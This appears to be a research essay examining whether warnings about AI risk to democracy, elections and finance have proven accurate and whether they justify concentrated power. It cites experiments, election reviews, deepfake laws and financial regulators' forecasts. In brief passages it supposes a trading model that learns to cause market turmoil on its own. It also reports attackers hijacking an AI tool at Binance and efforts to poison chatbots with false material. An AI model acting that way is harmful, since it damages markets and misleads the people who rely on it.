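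For three of the same five questions about democracy, a simple correlation is misleading because it has the opposite sign to the causal estimate. People who worried more about the virus were slightly less likely to want a strong leader, for example, but the experiment found that added worry increased support for one. Alsan and colleagues think the signs differ because people who took the virus seriously also tended to care more about democratic procedures.

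The experiment has its own weakness, which is that its pages both frightened people and explained why restrictions would work, an efficacy message in Witte's sense. Some participants may have accepted restrictions because they understood them better, not because they were more afraid. Alsan and colleagues found little sign that the pages worked by changing worries about the economy or surveillance, but this does not rule out better understanding as the explanation. This is less of a problem for the estimates from local deaths, since people do not learn how distancing works from a rise in deaths.

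Willingness to give up rights also varied with people's position in society. The quarter with the lowest incomes were 14 percentage points less willing than the quarter with the highest. Black Americans were 8 points less willing than white Americans, while people whose party was in power were 4 points more willing than others. South Koreans who had come from North Korea during the Korean War, or had a close relative who did, were also less willing. People who have had reason to distrust governments seem more reluctant to give up rights in a crisis.

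### Cyberattacks and disinformation

Cyberattacks resemble the harms people fear from AI more closely than a virus does, but experiments on them have produced conflicting results. Snider, Shandler and colleagues (2021), in *Cyberattacks, cyber threats, and attitudes toward cybersecurity policies*, showed 1,022 Israelis simulated television reports of attacks on national infrastructure. The reports made people feel more threatened, which increased their support for strict cybersecurity rules. Those who saw a lethal attack tended to favour making the government alert citizens to attacks, which is a duty on the government as much as a power, while those who saw a non-lethal attack were keener on oversight. Fear made people want action, but not always concentrated control.

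*Experimenting with Threat* (Snider, Hefetz and colleagues, 2025) found in two experiments with British participants that only news reports of lethal attacks increased support for surveillance. By contrast, *Cyber scares and prophylactic policies* (Arsenault, Kreps and colleagues, 2024) found that support in the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel did not depend on whether an attack was lethal or on whether it was digital or conventional. Country mattered much more, with Israelis generally the most favourable to surveillance and Americans the least, whichever report they had seen. This result compares one kind of attack with another, so it does not show whether an attack of any kind raises support.

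*Terrorism, Perceived Threat, and Support for Surveillance* (Snider, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes the most vivid of these experiments. In March 2021, 163 Israelis put on virtual reality headsets and sat on a bench in a simulated railway station. Most of them saw the train derail and explode, followed by a news broadcast that blamed either hackers or a bomb for seven deaths. The control group saw the train arrive safely. Everyone then answered questions about security cameras and about whether the state should monitor private conversations on social networks.

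The attacks had no significant average effect on support for surveillance. People who felt the nation was under greater threat supported it more, by about 0.39 points on a six-point scale for each point of perceived threat. But this is a correlation between answers to one questionnaire, which everyone completed after the simulation. Someone who already favoured surveillance might have reported a high threat whatever happened in the simulation.

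The experiment, with 118 people in the attack groups and 45 in the control group, was also too small to rule out an average-sized effect. Fear appeals in the meta-analysis had an average effect of 0.29 standard deviations, which a comparison of this size would detect only about 40% of the time. Israelis are also used to terrorism and already favour surveillance more than Americans and Britons do, which left less room for a simulated attack to change their views.

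Warnings about disinformation are the closest parallel to warnings about AI, because the threat is technological and the remedy gives someone authority over what others may say. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2024), in *Negative Downstream Effects of Alarmist Disinformation Discourse*, gave some Americans a text that stressed the dangers of disinformation without qualification and others a balanced text. The alarmist text made people see a greater danger and increased their support for heavily restrictive regulation of online speech. The balanced text made them see a smaller danger and did not increase that support.

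This experiment covers three of the four steps at once, from a message to greater worry to support for a restrictive power. The effects were fairly small, and neither text significantly changed people's support for democracy. Still, the result suggests that people who write warnings can discuss a danger publicly without pushing readers towards the harshest remedy.

Competition with a rival can also make people accept a new power. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, a 2025 review of public attitudes, describes a 2015 American experiment on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. Support was 61% when the weapons would protect American soldiers and work better than the alternatives, and 41% when they would be used to attack and were no more effective. Support also rose when people learned that other countries or violent groups were developing such weapons.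 Leaders may therefore win support for military AI more easily by warning about a foreign AI project than by warning about a danger to all humanity.

### Whom people want in charge of AI

Someone who wants strict rules for AI may still not want one agency or company to make them. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, the preference for government over company control was only about a quarter as strong as the preference for safety over innovation, and the preference for international over national rules was similarly small. Chinese, German, British and American participants favoured government control, while Brazilians slightly preferred letting companies regulate themselves. Chinese participants preferred national to international rules, and Americans had no clear preference between them.

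People clearly preferred government control for AI in policing and warfare, but not for AI in the workplace. Those with high incomes, higher education and professional jobs preferred government control more strongly than others did, although they put less emphasis on safety. The officials and legislators who decide whether to create a new agency mostly come from that group, so surveys of the general public may not accurately predict how these decision-makers will react.

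An earlier American survey suggests that people can worry about AI and still distrust the state. Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, surveyed 400 registered voters and 120 AI experts. The voters considered AI's risks more likely and more damaging than the experts did, and more of them wanted development to slow down or stop. Yet they were warier than the experts of leaving the problem to national governments. More than half of each group preferred international treaties, intergovernmental organisations and non-governmental organisations, while about 26% of voters and 15% of experts chose technology companies.

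Bullock and colleagues found the same tension within the public. People who saw more risk in AI tended to trust governments less on it, with a correlation of −0.31. On a seven-point scale, trust in governments averaged only 3.09, while support for the worldwide ban on large data centres averaged 4.64. Enforcing such a ban would require inspectors with authority in every country that could build these centres. The question did not mention inspectors, so people who support a ban in principle may object when they learn who would enforce it.

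These surveys do not show whether the public would accept concentrated control, because none of them described it to respondents. A government regulator can be subject to courts, elections and a free press, or to none of them. "International" could mean a treaty that any country may leave or an agency with its own inspectors. Someone who chooses government over companies may only want elected politicians to be able to overrule a chief executive.

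### When people hear what the remedy costs

In most of these experiments, participants hear about a danger but not about the drawbacks of the remedy. Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues (2023), in *The Health of Democracies during the Pandemic*, included the drawbacks. In an experiment with 8,206 people in five Western democracies, they told some participants how China and South Korea had infringed civil liberties to contain COVID-19. Those participants became less willing to give up their own rights and more worried that rights would erode over the long term. Their general support for democratic procedures did not rise, so the information did not undo the wider effect of fear on their attitude to democracy.

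Economic costs can also reduce support. For *Trading-off health safety, civil liberties, and unemployment based on communication strategies* (2025), Veseli, Seifert and colleagues asked Germans under lockdown in April and May 2020 to vote in an imaginary referendum on whether to keep the restrictions. In two experiments, with 866 and 817 people, they described only how many more people would catch the virus or die if the restrictions ended. In a third, with 1,564 people, they added that unemployment would rise if the restrictions stayed.

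Most people voted to keep the restrictions in all three experiments, but those who had read about unemployment were significantly more likely to vote to lift them. This comparison is between separate samples, so it is weaker evidence than a comparison between groups within one experiment. Still, all the voting took place within two weeks, while participants were living under the restrictions.

An experiment that describes only the danger therefore probably overstates how much power people would grant after a public debate. Opponents of an AI bill would have time to describe its drawbacks, as David Sacks did when he said that audits would burden small companies. The estimates may be more realistic for emergency orders, which a government can issue before critics can respond.

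### How long the support lasts

The weekly surveys in Alsan and colleagues' main study provide the best evidence on whether fear has a lasting effect. Between the end of March and mid-June 2020, infections fell, people became less worried, and their willingness to give up rights declined by up to a fifth of a standard deviation. The link between worry and willingness stayed about the same for most of a year. Support for restrictions rose and fell with fear, and there was no sign that people got used to having fewer rights.

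A leader who wants a power to last would need either to keep people worried or to obtain the power while they were still afraid. The second approach can work because some actions are easier to take than to reverse. In the experiment, people who became more worried were also more interested in a contact-tracing app. An app, like a law, can remain in use after the worry that led people to accept it has faded.

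There is much less evidence of this kind about AI. Hoes and Gilardi questioned each participant only once, so their experiments cannot show how long the added worry lasted. During a pandemic, people also get regular information about the danger, such as weekly deaths, so their fear can subside when the figures improve. Nobody publishes a weekly figure for the risk of losing control of AI. Fear of AI might fade quickly without reminders, or it might persist because people get no news that the danger has fallen.

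### An experiment that would test the whole claim

No published experiment seems to have tested whether warning people of AI catastrophe makes them accept a specific concentration of power. The disinformation study comes closest, but it was about a different danger. The experiments on AI headlines measured only beliefs about risk, and the surveys that asked about bans did not try to change how afraid people were.

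A suitable experiment would randomly vary both the warning participants read and the power they judge. One group would read about an AI catastrophe, and another would read an equally long article about AI that did not mention one. Each participant would then judge one of two proposals for a federal agency that could stop a company from training a dangerous model. In one, the agency would have to publish its reasons, companies could appeal to a court, and the power would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it. In the other, the agency could act in secret, with no appeal and no end date.

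The results would be evidence for Thiel's view if the warning raised support for the unchecked agency more than for the checked one. If support rose from 60% to 68% for the checked agency and from 30% to 38% for the unchecked one, fear would have made people keener on action in general, without making concentrated control more attractive relative to the alternative. If support for the unchecked agency rose to 45% instead, that would be evidence for Thiel's view. An experiment that offered only the unchecked agency could not show whether people wanted concentrated power or any protection at all.

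Detecting a difference of five percentage points between the two increases, with the usual 80% chance of success, would take about 3,100 people in each of the four groups, or 12,500 in total. That is slightly more than Hoes and Gilardi recruited for all three of their experiments. Detecting a three-point difference would take almost three times as many.

Researchers could add groups to test other parts of the argument. They could attribute the same warning to a president, the head of an AI company or a scientist with nothing to gain. To test for probability neglect, they could tell some participants that the chance of catastrophe is 1% and others that it is 50%. Another group could read about the dangers of an unchecked agency as well as the dangers of AI. Researchers could also offer to send a message to each participant's representative in Congress, since what people say in a survey may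 differ from what they do.

Researchers would then need to question the same people again after a few weeks and after six months, and to run a smaller version of the study with legislators and their staff. If the public accepted the unchecked agency for only two weeks, that would be of little use to a government whose bill took a year to pass, but it could matter a great deal to one that could act by emergency order.

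## Whether the warnings about AI and elections came true, and what they were used for

Warnings about elections are easier to check than warnings about extinction, because elections happen on known dates. At least 83 elections took place in 2024, and prominent people had spent the previous year predicting how AI would affect those elections.

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate panel that AI's potential to manipulate voters was among his "areas of greatest concern". At the same hearing he suggested that the government license companies to develop and release models above a certain capability level, CNN (2023) reported. That December, in an Associated Press story carried by Fortune (2023), the AI researcher Oren Etzioni said he expected "a tsunami of misinformation", though he could not prove it and hoped to be wrong. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum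 published a survey of risk specialists. Its *These are the 3 biggest emerging risks the world is facing* (2024) ranked misinformation and disinformation first among the risks of the next two years, and warned that they "may radically disrupt electoral processes in several economies".

Of these three, only Altman asked for a new power, and Congress never created the licence. The Forum even warned in its survey report about one likely remedy, that governments might be "increasingly empowered to control information based on what they determine to be 'true'" (quoted in ASIS International's *In a Vital Election Year, Disinformation Woes Top the Chart*, 2024). None of the forecasts included a figure, and a prediction that something "may" happen cannot strictly be proved wrong, but one can still ask whether anything like a tsunami arrived.

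### What the reviews of 2024 counted

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, confirmed 16 viral fakes in the British general election of July 2024 and 11 in that summer's French and European Parliament elections combined, according to IET (2024). It found no conclusive evidence that AI-generated falsehoods had meaningfully affected any result that year. Sam Stockwell, its lead researcher on elections, gave a parliamentary committee two reasons in *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute*. Misleading AI content was scarce compared with false statements by politicians and influencers, and the people who watched the fakes often agreed with them already.

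In *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections*, Meta's president of global affairs, Clegg (2024), wrote that AI content on political and social topics made up less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers rated on the company's services, which include Facebook and Instagram, during that year's major elections. That figure leaves out any fake so convincing that nobody flagged it, and it doesn't cover other companies' platforms. Clegg noted that fictitious videos about the US election, which American intelligence linked to Russia, appeared on X and Telegram. Meta also had an interest in a reassuring answer, since it makes AI models and runs platforms where fakes would spread.

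Kapoor and Narayanan, the Princeton researchers who prefer resilience to restriction, examined all 78 cases in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in the year's elections. Their paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. A Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his voice to talk to voters, and Venezuelan journalists had AI avatars read the news so that the government could not punish the presenters. For each of the other 39, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that making a similar fake without AI, for instance by hiring a voice actor or video editor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. A separate project that documented false claims about the US election found cruder tricks, such as slowing down a speech to make the speaker sound drunk, seven times as often as AI fakes.

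A few hundred dollars buys only one fake, however, and a campaign that wanted a thousand in ten languages would save a great deal by using AI. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that the hard part is getting people to see and believe a fake, and that extra fakes mostly compete for the attention of partisans who already agree. They had predicted before 2024 that AI would cause no misinformation apocalypse, so they had reason to welcome the result. They acknowledge that the database may have many gaps. A similar list from the German Marshall Fund, which started earlier, had 133 entries.

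### Why a count of fakes does not measure votes

All of these reviews counted or classified fakes, which does not show whether the fakes changed any results. To change a result, a fake has to reach people who might vote differently, convince them, and change whether or how enough of them vote to overcome the margin. Ten thousand fakes seen only by loyal partisans may change no votes, while a single recording could decide a race with a margin of a few hundred.

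Researchers don't have a standard way to measure this. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, notes that there is no agreed framework for estimating the impact of foreign influence operations. A fake that cut a candidate's support from 50% to 49.5% could reverse a close result. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop, an experiment would need about 157,000 people in each of two random groups, one shown the fake and one not. A small effect could therefore have escaped every review of the 2024 elections, but radical disruption in several countries would have been much harder to miss.

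The clearest measured effect on voters comes from conversations with AI models, not from fakes. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues had Americans chat with an AI model that argued for one of the 2024 presidential candidates. A model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. Participants had agreed to join a study and knew they were talking to an AI, so the result shows that models can persuade people, not that they swung any election. It suggests that warnings about forged videos may have focused on the wrong use of the technology.

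### The 2026 midterms and foreign operations

The forecasters of 2023 look better if one gives them three years. American campaigns hardly used AI in advertisements in 2024, when the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political ads, detected less than $50,000 of spending on them. The project's running counts for the 2026 midterms come from Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) and Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*:

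| Count published or ending in | Ads found | Spending | Ads with no AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 33 | about $20 million | 52% |
| Early September 2026 | 164 | just under $80 million | 69% |
| 11 October 2026 | 220 | over $137 million | over 70% |

Political campaigns had spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads by the end of the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, and 90% of the ads came from groups affiliated with the Republicans, according to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026).

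These are minimum figures, because viewers often cannot tell that an ad contains AI. The true share of ads without a label may also be higher, because the project finds ads partly by searching for AI labels. A missing label does not make an ad deceptive, and some campaigns used AI simply to replace stock footage of a handshake. But in the Texas Senate race, the Republican Ken Paxton ran an ad in which an AI version of the Democrat James Talarico wrote in a Bible with a crayon and delivered an invented monologue on God and gender. Talarico had tried to ban such deepfakes by law.

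Spending shows only what campaigns hoped would work, and nobody seems to have published research measuring how these ads affected votes. Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that people might absorb a false claim even when they recognise the video as AI, and that some might decide to believe nothing. Both effects are plausible but untested for 2026.

Foreign influence operations began using AI before most American campaigns. Around Taiwan's election of January 2024, faked videos spread invented stories about the outgoing president, Tsai Ing-wen, including a "secret history" of her. Microsoft said this China-based operation was the first time it had confirmed a state using AI-made material to sway a foreign election, but the deception quickly came to light (Carr and Köhler, 2024, *AI-pocalypse Now?*). Stockwell told the parliamentary committee that networks linked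 to the Russian government put xenophobic AI-generated images on Facebook pages during the British campaign that summer. Meta found that AI gave the covert networks on its services only small gains in productivity and output in 2024. Clegg wrote that the company could still disrupt them because its investigators look at how accounts behave, not what they post.

New methods appeared in 2025. *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots* (Stockwell, 2025) describes attempts to lower turnout and to plant false material where chatbots would pick it up and repeat it. Conclusions drawn from the quiet year of 2024 therefore apply only to the tools used that year.

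### Romania's annulled election

In December 2024 Romania's Constitutional Court cancelled a presidential election, the strongest power available against election interference. Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate who was almost unknown a few weeks earlier, had unexpectedly won the first round on 24 November. The court validated that result on 2 December. Two days later President Klaus Iohannis declassified intelligence notes from a meeting of the national defence council. On 6 December, less than two days before the run-off, the judges unanimously annulled the whole election, according to Election Judgments, a collection of court rulings.

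The notes mainly described a campaign on TikTok. Some 25,000 accounts had become very active in the two weeks before the vote, and one user had paid about $381,000 to people who promoted Georgescu. Georgescu himself had declared no campaign spending. The intelligence services also reported more than 85,000 attempted cyberattacks on election systems and thought the attacker had the resources of a state. But later that month the Romanian news site Snoop reported the tax authority's finding that Iohannis's former party, the National Liberal Party, had paid for a TikTok campaign that ended up helping Georgescu.

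Romania's Constitutional Court cancelled the 2024 presidential election on its own initiative, relying on Article 146(f) of the constitution, which makes it responsible for seeing that presidential elections follow the rules (Constitutional Court of Romania press release, 2024). Radio Moldova's *Romania's Constitutional Court cancels 2024 presidential election* reported that the judges found irregularities at every stage, which had distorted the vote, denied the candidates equal opportunities and broken campaign finance rules. They also accused Georgescu of using "non-transparent and election code-violating digital technologies, as well as artificial intelligence", according to OSW's *Romania* (2024).

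Little published evidence supported that reference to AI. Coordinated accounts, undeclared payments and cyberattacks do not require generative AI, and no deepfake was central to the case. TikTok's recommendation system is AI in a broad sense, but every candidate on the platform depended on it. The court's power was much older than the warnings about AI, and the finding on campaign money would have supported the ruling without those warnings.

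Critics of the court's decision to annul Romania's presidential election objected mainly to its speed and the thin evidence behind it. Verfassungsblog's *The Second Round that Wasn’t* (2024) called the decision "extreme and deeply concerning" and stressed that the same judges had declined to annul the vote four days earlier. Gabriel Elefteriu of the Council on Geostrategy told Brussels Signal (2025) that the documents contained no concrete evidence of Russian interference. In Poland, PISM's *Constitutional Court Nullifies Romania's Presidential Election* treated the case as proof of Russia's ability to interfere, although it described Georgescu's campaign as only "possibly" supported by Russia.

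The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, then set out general standards. Its *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025) advised courts not to annul an election solely on the basis of classified intelligence, because outsiders cannot verify it, and to act on their own initiative only in exceptional circumstances. Romania Insider's *Venice Commission concludes Romania's annulment of presidential elections was problematic* judged that the Romanian ruling had breached most of these principles, but that was the news site's own interpretation. The Council of Europe's *Conditions and legal standards* (2025) makes clear that the commission had declined to examine the facts of the case.

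Proof of illegal funding is a better basis for overturning an election than suspicion about an online campaign or proof that the campaign changed the result. Bank records can establish illegal funding, and a candidate can contest them. A court that required proof of a changed result could almost never act, since nobody can measure the campaign's effect, but allowing it to act on suspicion would let it overturn any result that the authorities dislike.

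The ruling kept Iohannis in office beyond the end of his term, until he resigned in February 2025 under threat of impeachment. Election officials barred Georgescu from the rerun, which the centrist Nicușor Dan won that May.

### Laws against election deepfakes

In the United States, the warnings led to state legislation, while the federal government did almost nothing. By June 2026, more than 30 states had passed laws on AI-generated media that apply to political ads, according to the law firm Wiley's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026). Most require a label rather than banning the media. In an early test of Oregon's law, state officials are investigating whether Jonathan Lockwood, who lost a Republican primary for Congress in May 2026, posted AI videos without the required disclosure, OPB (2026) reported.

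California passed two stronger laws, but a court blocked them. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, an online political satirist, posted a parody campaign ad in which a clone of Kamala Harris's voice mocked her candidacy. Governor Gavin Newsom said that manipulating a voice like this should be illegal, and in September he signed both laws. One let people sue over "materially deceptive" election content distributed in the 120 days before a vote. The other required large platforms to remove or label such content.

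Kohls sued the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta. In October 2024, in *Kohls v. Bonta*, the federal judge John Mendez suspended most of the first law, which he called "a hammer instead of a scalpel". The law exempted parody only if the maker added a label in letters as large as the largest text on the screen, and in Kohls's video the label would have filled the screen. In August 2025 Mendez struck that law down as a violation of free speech, reasoning that the state could have answered false speech in less restrictive ways, such as correcting it. He did not find that deepfakes are harmless. He also ruled against the second law, because a federal statute protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

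A similar law in Minnesota has fared better so far. In January 2025 a federal judge refused to suspend it during a challenge by Kohls and a state legislator, but did not decide whether it violated free speech. She also excluded an expert's statement on the dangers of deepfakes because it cited nonexistent articles generated by an AI model.

Judges with the power to strike down a law are an important safeguard, because some governments have used laws against falsehood to prosecute journalists. In October 2022 Turkey's parliament made it a crime, with up to three years in prison, to spread false information about security or public order in a way that could disturb the peace. Two months later police arrested Sinan Aygül, a local journalist who had tweeted an allegation that police officers and soldiers had sexually abused a girl. He had withdrawn the story and apologised, but in February 2023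 a court sentenced him to ten months. The government's stated reason for the law was to fight disinformation, not AI. Parliament passed it several weeks before ChatGPT was released, with elections due the following year. A ban on AI falsehoods would need to define "false" more narrowly than Turkey did and let someone other than the people offended by the speech decide what is false.

The Turing Institute made more modest requests, perhaps because its own research had found little damage. In *Lessons Learned*, Stockwell (2025) wanted social media companies to give outsiders access to data on harmful disinformation campaigns. Outsiders could then check future warnings more fully than the reviews of 2024 could check earlier ones.

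### Whether defences prevented the harm

Perhaps 2024 was quiet because the warnings worked, as in Taleb's example of the cockpit doors. In February 2024, dozens of technology companies signed an accord promising to help prevent deceptive AI content from interfering with elections. According to Clegg, Meta's image generator refused 590,000 requests for pictures of Trump, Harris, Biden and the two vice-presidential candidates in the month before the US election. That figure counts all refused requests, many of which may have come from people who wanted a joke for their friends.

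The refusals are unlikely to explain much. Anyone who meant to deceive could use another generator or, as Kapoor and Narayanan found, pay a few hundred dollars for a fake made without AI. If Meta's filter had been stopping many fakes, they should have appeared through other tools.

The evidence for deterrence is somewhat stronger. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the primary. The recording took 20 minutes and cost one dollar to make. The consultant behind it faced a $6 million fine and criminal charges, and PolitiFact noted that nobody repeated the trick on that scale. A jury later acquitted him, but the fine alone might put others off. But rules against such calls were already years old, so any deterrence can't be entirely due to warnings about AI. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) offers more direct evidence.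 It finds that influencers and political consultants often made their use of AI obvious, and attributes this to a wish to limit legal and reputational damage.

Because states passed their laws at different times, researchers could test this properly by comparing the share of AI ads that carry a label before and after each law took effect, and comparing that change with the change in states that had no law at the time. If the laws work, the share should rise first in the states that passed them first. The national figures are discouraging. The share of AI ads without a label rose from about half in May 2026 to over 70% in October, when more than half the states had laws. But much of that spending may have been in states without a law, and the later counts used a different kind of sample. To learn whether a label protects voters, researchers would also have to show people the same ad with and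 without it.

### Whether alarm itself lowers trust

Warnings can do some of the damage they predict. During the 2024 British election, people online accused a real parliamentary candidate of being an AI invention because his photograph looked edited, and he received abuse as a result. Stockwell blames persistent exaggeration of the AI threat for creating conditions where such theories thrive. Politicians can exploit the same suspicion by dismissing an embarrassing recording as fake, an advantage researchers call the liar's dividend.

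One rumour about one candidate does not establish a general loss of trust, but experiments also provide evidence of one. In *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (2022), John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow warned some Americans about deepfakes before they watched political videos. The warning made people more likely to disbelieve real videos and did not help them pick out the fakes. However, the alarmist text about disinformation in Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's experiment did not change people's support for democracy, so people can distrust what they see without coming to distrust elections.

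FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026) reports a Marist University poll from March 2026 in which 85% of Americans thought that AI-generated political content would spread misinformation about the midterms. The poll cannot show how much of this belief came from warnings and how much came from what people had seen for themselves. Stockwell advises officials to avoid negative speculation that could damage confidence in election results. In 2024, officials could do this by telling voters how few fakes anyone had found. After a campaign with $187 million behind its AI ads, they would also have to tell voters which ads were false.

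## Whether the warnings about AI and financial collapse hold up, and what they were used for

A financial crisis has no scheduled date, so a warning of one can go years without being proved right or wrong. But people can check the steps by which AI might cause a crisis, because most of them happened at banks and among traders before they had advanced AI.

### How AI could turn a small loss into a crisis

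The most common warning concerns herding. If many banks and funds rely on the same model, or on different models that learned from the same data, they will tend to sell at the same time. Buyers become scarce, the price falls further, and the lower price may prompt the models to sell more.

Suppose ten funds hold shares in the same company, and each sells all its shares once the price has fallen by a set amount. Each sale would lower the price by another 1% of its starting level. Bad news then lowers the price by 2%.

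- If the funds use ten different models, which sell after falls of 2%, 4%, 6% and so on up to 20%, only one fund sells. The price ends 3% down.
- If all ten use one model that sells after a 2% fall, they all sell, and the price ends 12% down.
- If five funds share that model and the others sell after falls of 4%, 8%, 12%, 16% and 20%, the five shared-model sales take the fall to 7%. That sets off the 4% fund, whose sale sets off the 8% fund, and the price ends 9% down.

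When half the funds share a model, two-thirds of the extra damage to the price occurs, because two funds that chose their own models end up following the group.

The example leaves out bargain hunters, who normally buy when a price falls well below what a share is worth. But bargain hunters need time to decide, and automated traders can finish selling before any person reacts. In the Flash Crash of May 2010, American share indices that were already down that day fell another 5–6% within minutes, then rebounded almost as quickly. American exchanges now pause trading for 15 minutes once the S&P 500 is down 7%. If the share in the example were the whole market, that pause would begin after the fifth sale. Bitcoin trades around the clock on many exchanges and has no market-wide pause.

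Herding can happen without advanced AI. In August 2007 several computer-driven hedge funds lost heavily within days, probably because they held similar positions and one fund's sales pushed down the value of the others' holdings. AI makes this danger worse if it makes firms more alike, but it could have the opposite effect if cheap tools let each firm build its own model.

Banks also depend on the same few suppliers. A failure at Amazon's cloud business in October 2025 disrupted several British banks at once, though service returned within about a day. A faulty update to a popular AI model might be harder to notice, since the model could keep running while producing bad loan assessments at dozens of banks. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 75% of British financial firms said they used AI, but only 2% of the uses they reported involved fully autonomous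 decisions. Those figures are two years old, and AI agents have improved greatly since.

Finally, criminals or hostile states could use AI to steal from a bank by finding flaws in its software or tricking its staff. The bank might be able to absorb the loss, but the theft would become a crisis if customers of other banks, unable to tell whether their own money was safe, all tried to withdraw it. A false rumour of an attack could have the same effect.

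### A crash in AI shares is a different danger

In January 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a capable model that it said had been cheap to train. The shares fell because investors had become less sure that AI companies would need so many expensive chips, not because an AI system had malfunctioned.

In November 2026, the Bank of England warned of this kind of loss. According to *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (Reuters, 2026), the Bank said the largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds that year, and described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in an AI company that spends the money on the chipmaker's products. Both companies report growth, but if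 the AI company fails, the chipmaker loses both its investment and a customer.

The two dangers need different remedies. A pause in trading can interrupt mass automated selling, but it cannot help a company repay the debt on a data centre that nobody wants to use. The dangers could still occur together. Disappointing profits could start a fall in AI shares, similar trading models could deepen it, and a bankrupt AI supplier could leave its banking customers without a service they need.

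### What the regulators predicted

Gary Gensler made the boldest forecast. As chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, he told the Financial Times in October 2023 that without swift action it was "nearly unavoidable" that AI would trigger a financial crisis within a decade. He expected people to find afterwards that too many firms had relied on one model or one supplier of data. He did not know where the crisis would start, but suggested the mortgage market or part of the stock market. Gensler had described the same danger in a 2020 paper with Lily Bailey, before he joined the SEC, so he did not invent it to win powers for the agency.

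The Financial Stability Board, which brings together central banks, finance ministries and regulators from the largest economies, was more cautious in *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It said that firms trading in similar ways, dependence on a few suppliers, cyberattacks and poorly understood models could make the financial system more fragile. The Board did not know how widely firms used AI for important decisions, and wanted authorities to collect better data. It thought existing rules already covered many of the weaknesses.

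In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, also treated herding as a possibility. Its paper, *Financial Stability in Focus*, added that a trading model might learn that turmoil is profitable and act to make it more likely without being told to. The committee was uncertain how quickly firms would adopt such systems and planned to monitor them. The Bank's warning of November 2026 had stronger evidence behind it, because bonds can be counted, but it also left open whether AI would earn the profits that investors expected.

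No crisis since 2023 matches Gensler's description, but this is weak evidence against his forecast, which runs until 2033. If a crisis were certain to come within the ten years, and equally likely in each, there would still be a 70% chance of none in the first three. Even if none came by 2033, he could say that regulators had acted swiftly enough to prevent it. The Board and the Bank gave no probabilities, so nobody can score their forecasts either.

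### The Binance theft

In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks, as Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported. Two months later, thieves took more than $6.3 billion within minutes from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, according to ABC News' *FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance* (2026). The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group.

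Whether AI made the theft possible is in dispute. Binance's investigation, which Futurism reported in November, found that the attackers had spent months preparing, held sham job interviews and hijacked an AI tool. Ori Segal, a security executive, told The Jerusalem Post that the tool was one of Binance's own and that the other steps needed no AI. He considered it new that the victim had AI, not that the attacker did. If he is right, the theft is little evidence of the danger from criminals armed with powerful models, but it supports a more ordinary warning that companies connect AI tools to valuable systems before they know how to guard them.

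The theft did not set off the kind of run on other institutions that turns a loss into a crisis. Binance replaced the stolen tokens with company funds, according to The New Indian Express's *FBI accuses North Korea of stealing over $6 billion* (2026), and customers who expect to get their money back have less reason to rush to withdraw it. An exchange with smaller reserves might have failed.

The authorities responded with a modest request. Greig (2026) reported in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* that the FBI published a list of the thieves' cryptocurrency addresses and urged companies to block transactions with them. Outsiders could look up the listed addresses.

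### A warning with its evidence withheld

Banks use cryptography to keep payments private and to prove that an instruction comes from a customer. Someone who could forge those proofs could steal money without breaking into a bank. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They said the weaknesses lay in the mathematics itself and had always existed, but were not "an immediate threat to the public". The companies did not name the affected algorithms or publish their methods.

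By then the news had been leaking out for days. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, and two other federal bodies jointly announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in current use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat". In a separate notice that day, the NSA alone called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). Both assessments can be true, because a flaw that only a powerful state could exploit would hardly endanger an online shopper but could expose military secrets.

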